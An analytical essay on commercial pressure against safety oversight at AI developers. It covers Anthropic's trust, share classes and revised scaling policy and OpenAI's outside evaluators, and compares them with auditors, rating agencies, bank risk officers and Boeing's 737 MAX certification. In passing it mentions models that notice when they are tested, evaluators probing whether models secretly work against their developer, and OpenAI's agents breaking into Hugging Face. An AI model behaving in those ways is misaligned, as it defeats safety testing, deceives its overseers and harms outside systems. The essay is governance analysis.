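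These terms protect the founders from other shareholders, but the founders are large shareholders themselves. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, counting some options and unvested stock. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. If the founders keep their pledges to give away 80% of their shares, each would still have about $4 billion. Someone with that much money may well care more about the company's purpose than about another billion. But the voting structure only prevents other shareholders from outvoting the founders over the share price, and doesn't make the founders indifferent to it.

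Anthropic's founders also run the company. Before February 2026, its safety policy left the final judgment on whether a model met its requirements to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, held the latter post from late 2024. A founder who wants to launch therefore doesn't face a separate group of founders who can refuse. Any disagreement would have to arise among the seven founders, who have worked together for a long time.

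### What the trust can stop, and who can stop the trust

The trustees own no shares, which makes the trust the only body with real power at either company that has no direct financial interest in a launch. But using that power takes time because, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, they would have to persuade their directors to stop it, or remove them and elect others who would. The new majority could then overrule or replace the chief executive, but by then the model might have been on sale for weeks.

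Anthropic designed the trust for this slower role. It wants the trustees to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of always trying to be first to market. It does not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees could prevent a bad launch two years away if they understand the technology well enough to see it coming. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees and a well-known researcher on keeping AI systems under control, has since left. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

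Anthropic's trust took almost three years to gain a majority on the company's board. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023 that the trust had chosen one of the five directors. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of Novartis joined. Nobody has reported the trustees removing a director.

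After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, customers and investors worried about Anthropic's structure. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalled telling them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was planning the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. If Israel was right, his answer should have reassured investors more than people worried about safety, because a structure that prevents a clumsy board from suddenly dismissing a good chief executive also prevents a good board from suddenly dismissing a reckless one.

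When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes this as "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders' interests, with the required majority rising as the technology grew more powerful. In June 2026 Fortune cited a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

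That possibility alarmed some outsiders early on. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that because the trust exists to act against people with enormous incentives, a weakness in its founding agreement could leave it powerless in practice, even if nobody had intended that. The agreement was not public at the time, so critics could not check whether it had such a weakness.

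Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' votes come from their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most influence to people who have promised their money away, and they should be less tempted to protect it. But they may still want the share price to hold up so that their charities receive as much as possible.

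In November 2023, OpenAI's executives and staff had to threaten to leave for Microsoft before the board gave way. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff together have the legal power to vote down the trust, so they wouldn't need to make such a threat. That would do far less damage to the company, and it would make the trustees easier to defeat. The arrangement could also help safety, because committed founders and staff could overrule trustees who had lost interest in the mission.

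### Partners without votes

Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no vote on ordinary matters. The companies that bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering also received Class N shares, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. A cloud company can therefore own more than $100 billion of Anthropic without having a say in who directs it. The shares generally regain their votes when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

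But Google and Amazon have better ways to put pressure on Anthropic. They supply much of its computing power, and International Business Times reports that cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for about 48% of Anthropic's revenue. All three also sell competing models. If one of them made Claude less prominent in its catalogue, Anthropic's management would see the effect long before the annual meeting. Nobody has reported such a threat over a safety decision, and a cloud company that carried one out would lose its own share of the sales.

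Class N shares usefully prevent a partner from replacing the directors, but they do not change the commercial relationship. Microsoft also had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, and OpenAI's experience that year suggests that the commercial relationship is the larger danger.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in the S-1 that it may put its mission ahead of profit and that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the capitalized phrase "Company Purpose" in the filing and found a warning that Anthropic cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

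A company writes this part of a prospectus partly to protect itself from lawsuits. Investors who bought shares after reading that a launch might be delayed will find it harder to claim that the company misled them. The warning therefore gives a cautious director legal protection, but it doesn't oblige anyone to be cautious, and Anthropic could release every model on schedule without contradicting it.

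Anthropic also acknowledges that it is hard to judge a release. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*, it told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, which researchers may discover only after release. Models may also notice when they are being tested. Anthropic calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also says that competition pushes it to keep releasing more capable models.

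A committee with the power to block a model can hardly do so because of a danger that the tests missed, and an executive who wants to launch can point to the clean results. Anthropic's admission is a reason to require more than a passed test, such as a gradual release or limits that the company relaxes later. The passages of the filing that reporters have quoted contain no promise of that kind.

Better testing takes money and computing power that Anthropic could use elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic described dividing limited funds between computing, expensive staff and safety, without giving a figure for safety. In September 2026, Anthropic said safety work had used about 6% of its AI research computing during a sample week in July, but nothing in its share structure guarantees even that much. One week can't establish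 a trend, and some useful safety work needs few chips.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set required safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build larger models got ahead of its ability to meet those requirements, regardless of what rivals were doing.

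Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now consider holding back development over inadequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements.

Anthropic argued that a careful developer would achieve little by stopping alone. The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. It also argued that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards in Anthropic's plans, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. If no company can follow a rule without leaving the industry, the rule may not make anyone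 safer.

Critics suspect that Anthropic dropped the pledge because it had become expensive. The company was much smaller when it made the pledge in 2023. Its revenue for all of 2024 was $386 million, and it booked about 12 times that in the first quarter of 2026 alone. A pause in 2026 could have cost investors many billions of dollars, far more than it would have in 2023.

The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic's rivals grew stronger over the same years, and both explanations predict that Anthropic would drop the pledge at about this point. They differ on what Anthropic would do if it had a clear lead. A company that sincerely feared helping careless rivals should be willing to stop when none of them is close. In 2026 Anthropic postponed a new model's training by six weeks, which became public after it had dropped the pledge. The postponement shows that Anthropic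 can still accept a delay, although this one also protected its own property.

The old promise may have been weaker than it sounded. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic never made clear how it would decide to halt, and accuses its leaders of earlier giving investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic did delay some deployments until safeguards were ready. Stopping training was the most demanding part of the promise, and Anthropic gave the promise up without ever announcing that it had stopped training a model because of it.

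Even so, the change weakens people inside the company who want it to stop. Under the 2023 text, a safety researcher needed to show that the safeguards were inadequate. She now also needs to persuade management that Anthropic is far enough ahead, a commercial judgment that executives are better placed to make but easily biased about. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of competing AI teams, the leader cuts precautions when it sees a rival close behind. A fixed promise is one way to resist that temptation, but version 3.0 makes an exception when a rival is close.

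The trust had a chance to object, because the policy's own rules required the board to consult the trustees before approving changes, but those rules did not give them a veto. The new version took effect seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. No trustee has publicly criticized it; they may have agreed with Anthropic's argument, or disagreed and kept quiet. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic updated the policy again in August, when the trust's appointees did have a majority. That update appears not to have restored the unconditional pledge, since Anthropic still made a slowdown depend on the rest of the industry in the S-1 that followed.

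### OpenAI's outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with about the same access as its employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that their access was "nothing like employee level".

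The agreements give the evaluators more access than a customer or an ordinary tester would get. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. They will see unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behavior. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and chooses its own priorities within the agreed scope. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

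But these are short projects with fixed subjects. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehavior, including internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of some of OpenAI's safety tests and may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main reason to have an embedded evaluator.

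Evaluators can't stop a launch, so their main source of power is publication. Apollo's terms with OpenAI protect this fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. The limits are tighter on what Apollo learns in conversation. If an employee tells Apollo about a skipped safety review, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

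All three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's public promise. The researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, but Balesni's description of the talks fits the terms that OpenAI later published.

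Anthropic's agreement with METR allows broader access. OpenAI may widen its own program, and has said it intends to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027 and show it how test results influence release decisions. That would bring Transluce much closer to learning who can say no to a release and whether their objections are heeded.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of keeping these promises.

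Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no company breaks the law by ignoring it. It is most likely to affect developers that previously had no safety committee or outside reviewer, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had boards with such committees. The accord could also help a director who wants an audit that management resists, since she can point to the chief executive's signature.

The accord may have lowered the standard for OpenAI, because it calls for less than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. OpenAI cited the accord but not the pledge when it announced its four evaluators, which worried Mowshowitz. Outsiders should judge a company that has made two promises by the more demanding one.

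### Powers that people have used

The table sorts these provisions by whose money could influence the people in charge and by whether anyone is known to have used them against a commercial interest.

| Provision | Protection from investors | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | Strong on paper, but the Foundation owns a large stake and the boards overlap | None made public |
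| State attorneys general oversee OpenAI's promises | Strong, because the officials own nothing in the company | Helped preserve nonprofit control in 2025 |
| Anthropic's trust elects most directors | Strong, unless founders and staff overrule it | Appointments only |
| Founders control 50.1% of Anthropic's ordinary votes | Moves power to seven large shareholders | No known dispute with outside shareholders |
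| Partners' shares carry no vote | Blocks votes, but not pressure through sales or computing | No known dispute |
| Anthropic may pause if it has a significant lead | None, because management judges the lead | None announced |
| Evaluators at OpenAI can publish findings | Partial, because OpenAI agrees the scope | First projects began in November 2026 |

Only the attorneys general, who work outside the company, have visibly changed a plan that investors wanted. Directors may behave more carefully because they know the trust can remove them, even if the trustees never use that power or warn them. But trustees who never intended to use the power would be just as inactive.

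## Studies of auditors, rating agencies, banks and aircraft certification

Frontier AI developers, and known disputes inside them, are too few to test statistically whether commercial pressure neutralizes internal checks. Other industries have a longer record. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, banks pay their own risk officers and the agencies that rate the securities they sell, and Boeing employs some of the people who certify its aircraft. Like a developer's safety team, these overseers depend on the organization they are supposed to restrain.

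### Auditors and the clients they depend on

A company chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts, so a strict auditor risks losing the client. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, asked whether auditors were more lenient with the clients that mattered most to them. They studied the Big Five, the accounting firms that dominated the American market. No client mattered much to a whole firm, since even the largest made up less than 0.2% of the total sales of all the firm's clients. But local offices signed up the clients and issued the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of the total sales of an office's clients. Losing a big client could mean job cuts and lower pay for the partners.

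Reynolds and Francis studied 6,747 American companies in the 1996 financial year and the 499 offices that audited them. One test used going-concern reports, in which an auditor warns of substantial doubt that a company can keep operating for another year. Clients that receive such a warning are more likely to change auditors. The test covered the 2,439 companies with a loss or negative cash flow from operations, of which 224 (9.2%) received a warning. Reynolds and Francis estimated how the odds of a warning changed with a client's share of its office's business, holding constant the client's size, losses, debt, risk of bankruptcy and any warning the year before.

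Warnings became slightly more common as that share grew, whereas they would have become rarer if auditors went easy on important clients. The estimate implies that a share 10 percentage points larger went with about 13% higher odds of a warning, which would raise an average company's chance from 9.2% to roughly 10.2%. The difference is small, and if there were no real relationship, one at least this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

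The other test gave a firmer result. Profits include accruals, such as a sale counted this year that the customer pays for next year. Managers can use accruals to make profits look better or worse, so large unexplained ones suggest that the auditor has allowed the client more freedom. Among 4,952 companies, accruals not explained by revenue growth and equipment averaged 8.7% of assets. They were smaller by about 0.4% of assets when a client's share was 10 percentage points larger, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

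Reynolds and Francis attribute both results to reputation and the risk of lawsuits. An important client pays more, but a faulty audit of that client can also do the auditor more damage. They calculated that a lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would be for more than the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. They also cite evidence that offices whose audits the US securities regulator found deficient had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the same firm's other offices. In terms of the earlier model, the auditors' reasons to resist pressure grew at least as fast as their reasons to give in.

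An audit firm's local office keeps most of the revenue from a client, while the whole firm pays for a disastrous audit. Reynolds and Francis acknowledge that this could tempt a local partner to take risks at the firm's expense. The firms reduced the temptation by setting central rules on which clients to accept and by sharing profits across offices.

### How far the auditing result reaches

The study measured whether auditors treated important clients differently from less important ones, assuming they were objective with the latter. An office that was too lenient with everyone would therefore look the same as one that was properly strict with everyone. The comparison suits the critics' argument about AI, but it doesn't measure how good the audits were.

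The measure of a client's importance is also rough. Reynolds and Francis estimated fees from the logarithm of sales, which shrinks the differences between clients. A client with $1 billion in sales counts as only 1.5 times as important as one with $10 million. A large share therefore mostly means that the office has few publicly listed clients. (The results did survive when they left out the smallest and largest offices.)

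Francis sent a draft of *Does Size Matter?* to the regulator in September 2000 as evidence on a proposal to stop auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audited. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five audit firms. He wrote that he found no sign that dependence on large clients' fees made auditors less objective. Just over a year later, the energy company Enron went bankrupt. It had been one of the biggest clients of Arthur Andersen, another Big Five firm, and the scandal over Enron's accounts destroyed Andersen. A finding that holds on average across thousands of clients can still have a few terrible exceptions, and the critics fear such exceptions in AI.

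Later studies of client importance have had mixed results. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Li as also finding that auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the office. But *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* found that bigger offices were stricter. They issued more going-concern reports, and their clients showed less sign of managing earnings, even after controlling for each client's share of the office's business. Clients with large shares tend to be in small offices, so this finding weighs against the earlier result. An office with more experienced people may be better at resisting a client, or just better at noticing a problem.

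### Ratings for large issuers of mortgage securities

Rating agencies depend on fees from the issuers whose bonds they grade. In the early 2000s they graded huge numbers of mortgage-backed securities, which give investors a claim on the repayments from a pool of home loans. An issuer divides the pool into slices called tranches, and the junior tranches absorb the first losses. The agency decides how large the junior tranches must be for the rest to get the top grade, AAA.

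A more generous rating allows more of a loan pool to be sold as AAA, with a smaller cushion against losses. For a $100 million pool, a strict agency might require a $10 million cushion and rate $90 million AAA, while a lenient one might accept $6 million and rate $94 million AAA. If the loans lose $8 million, investors in the strict agency's AAA tranche lose nothing, while investors in the lenient agency's AAA tranche lose $2 million. The issuer prefers the lenient rating because AAA securities are easier to sell.

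*Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compared securities that large and small private issuers sold between 2000 and 2006. A larger fraction of the large issuers' deals received the AAA rating. When the market turned down, prices fell more for the large issuers' securities, both AAA and lower-rated, and the gap was concentrated in securities from 2004 to 2006. The researchers inferred that the agencies had given large issuers unduly favorable ratings, since better loans would not explain the larger price drops.

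Investors seem to have suspected this at the time. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, by the same economists, found that buyers in 2004–2006 demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers. The higher yields partly corrected for the ratings but did not make the agencies stricter. A large issuer paid somewhat more to borrow but still got the AAA rating that many institutions needed before they could buy.

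The evidence is indirect, because prices don't show what an agency's analysts thought or whether a manager overruled them. Large issuers may also have had worse loans in ways the agencies honestly missed. But the timing fits commercial pressure better, because business was plentiful during the boom and rising house prices hid bad loans, so leniency was most profitable when it was least likely to be noticed. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the critics' prediction that an overseer yields more as the client becomes more valuable.

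### Banks with powerful risk officers

Auditors and rating agencies work for firms separate from the ones they assess, but a bank's chief risk officer is an executive of the bank and has to restrain colleagues whose bonuses may depend on taking risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether the officer's standing mattered. Their sample was the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets.

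The study's index combined facts from the banks' annual reports and proxy statements. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. The index also covered whether the directors on the board's risk committee had worked in banking and how often the committee met.

Banks that scored high on Ellul and Yerramilli's index of risk controls in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008, traded fewer off-balance-sheet derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans. Their shares did only weakly better. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself as its controls changed from 2000 to 2008. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the distance from the middle of the ranking to the top sixth, was followed by a fall of 0.62 standard deviations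 in tail risk the next year. They measured tail risk by how badly a bank's shares did on the stock market's worst days. A revised version of the paper (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) extended the period to 1995–2010 and still found that higher scores went with lower tail risk, as well as higher returns on assets.

A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous assets, in which case researchers could mistake the effect of the bank's culture for the effect of the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli raised this problem and tried to address it by using each bank's earlier history to predict its controls. Their method helps when past risk influenced both the bank's controls and its choice of assets, but it's less convincing when the attitude of the bank's leaders changed. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets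 to have a board-level risk committee (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*). A reckless bank that sets up a committee because the law requires one may benefit much less than the correlation between strong controls and lower risk suggests.

The study also measured harm mostly through the bank's own shares and loans. A risk officer who prevents those losses protects the owners as well as the public, which is easier than getting a company to give up profit to protect outsiders. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, whose work Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to shareholders' did worse in the crisis. Giving executives more shares evidently doesn't replace having someone with the power to refuse risky business.

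Stulz also argued that once risk management moves beyond established quantitative models, company politics can easily take over. Banks had decades of data on loans and still misjudged mortgages. AI developers have much less evidence when they estimate what an unreleased model might do, so the standing of whoever makes the estimate may matter even more.

### Certifying the 737 MAX from inside Boeing

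The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, judge on its behalf whether an aircraft's systems and designs meet FAA rules. Boeing pays them and manages their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of its authorized representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020).

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a failed sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*The Design, Development & Certification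 of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

Boeing had a financial motive for at least one of its choices. According to CBS News, the committee found that Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new function because a new function could have brought more scrutiny and a requirement for pilots to train in simulators. That requirement would have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone.

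According to the committee's findings quoted by AirInsight, some authorized representatives failed to give the FAA important information about the aircraft, and in some instances a representative raised concerns inside Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) quotes the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". An outside regulator can therefore also give in to a company, especially when it relies on that company for information.

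The committee also described a refusal to pause production. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 program that exhausted workers under schedule pressure were bypassing established processes. He recommended temporarily stopping the production line, at a time when Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52. The two met more than five weeks later. By Pierson's account, when he said that the military would stop in such a situation, his superior answered that "the military is not a profit-making organization". That September *The Seattle Times* reported that managers had rejected other workers' requests for a pause because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price.

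None of the insiders' accounts from AI developers contains such an explicit commercial reason for refusing to stop. But Pierson could only recommend a halt, and he had no part in designing MCAS. The report leaves open whether the problems he saw on the production line contributed to either crash.

The survey recorded how people felt, and someone who feels pressure can still refuse an approval. It also didn't compare valuable aircraft programs with minor ones, so it can't show that pressure grew with the stakes. Congress investigated the MAX because it crashed, and the same system of delegation had approved other aircraft that did not crash. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, although much of it relies on Boeing's emails and records.

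Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, puts Boeing's losses from its mistakes in the billions of dollars. The prospect of such a loss did not make Boeing more careful, because it could restrain only managers who saw the danger. Suppose a crash would cost Boeing $4 billion. Saving $400 million would still look worthwhile to managers who thought it raised the chance of a crash by less than 10 percentage points, and managers who believed the design was safe would have put the increase close to zero.

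### Why some overseers held out

The overseers differed in several ways at once, so four cases cannot show which difference mattered most.

| Overseer | Who pays | Who bears the loss | How soon errors show | Who can punish from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five audit office | Many clients | Investors, and the whole audit firm if they sue | Often within a year or so | Courts and the securities regulator |
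| Rating agency | Issuers, some of them very large | Investors | After the boom ends | Investors who stop trusting it, but mostly too late |
| Bank risk officer | The bank | Shareholders, and the public if the state rescues the bank | Sometimes only in a crisis | Bank supervisors |
| Boeing's authorized representatives | Boeing | Passengers first, then Boeing | 17 months after the MAX entered service | The FAA, which relied on Boeing |

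Auditors and rating agencies make the most useful comparison because both are outside firms that depend on their clients' fees and a good reputation, yet the evidence suggests that auditors were strict and rating agencies lenient. Auditors faced ruinous lawsuits, and if a company failed, it would soon be clear that its auditor had given no warning. A generous rating could look correct for years while house prices rose, and US courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech. So payment by the client seems to do less damage when errors show quickly and the overseer is liable for them.

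The banks all paid their own risk officers and answered to much the same supervisors, but those that gave the officers more standing took less risk. The FAA had strong legal powers over Boeing and still failed, partly because the people who knew most worked for Boeing. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure after the crashes, in June 2019 and March 2020.

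### Which of these conditions hold at AI developers

A developer's safety team has one employer, and its members often own shares in the company, so they depend on it far more than an audit office depends on a typical client. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, so they are more independent. Outside evaluators can work for several developers, but there are few of them. Reynolds and Francis mention an Australian guideline that an audit office should not regularly get more than 15% of its fees from one client. An evaluator with equal business from all six companies that signed the White House accord would get almost 17% from each. Evaluators that take no fees still need the developers' permission to study their unreleased models.

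The loss from an AI developer's mistake falls mainly on outsiders, as it did on the passengers of the Boeing 737 MAX. Investors can sue an audit firm that approves false accounts, so the firm has its own reason to refuse. A developer's safety team has no separate business to lose. If it approves a dangerous model, victims will probably sue the developer, which may have wanted the approval.

Some errors come to light quickly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company found out within weeks and changed its security. But if a model helps somebody develop a pathogen, the harm might not be visible for years, and investigators might never trace it to the model. Auditors see many companies fail each year and can learn from the warnings they missed, whereas developers have released only a few models in the highest risk tiers and can't rely on catastrophes to reveal their mistakes.

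Outside punishment of AI developers is uneven. State attorneys general and the Commerce Department have constrained developers, but nobody licenses the people who approve models. Officials also rely heavily on what developers tell them, much as the FAA relied on Boeing.

A developer could adopt the banks' advantage, an overseer with real standing, without waiting for a new law. Outsiders could check parts of this. Anthropic's share listing requires it to publish its top executives' pay, so investors will be able to see whether anyone responsible for safety is among those executives. Ellul and Yerramilli also considered whether the directors on a risk committee knew the industry. By that standard, OpenAI's committee has an advantage because it includes Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher, while Anthropic's members came from pharmaceuticals and government.
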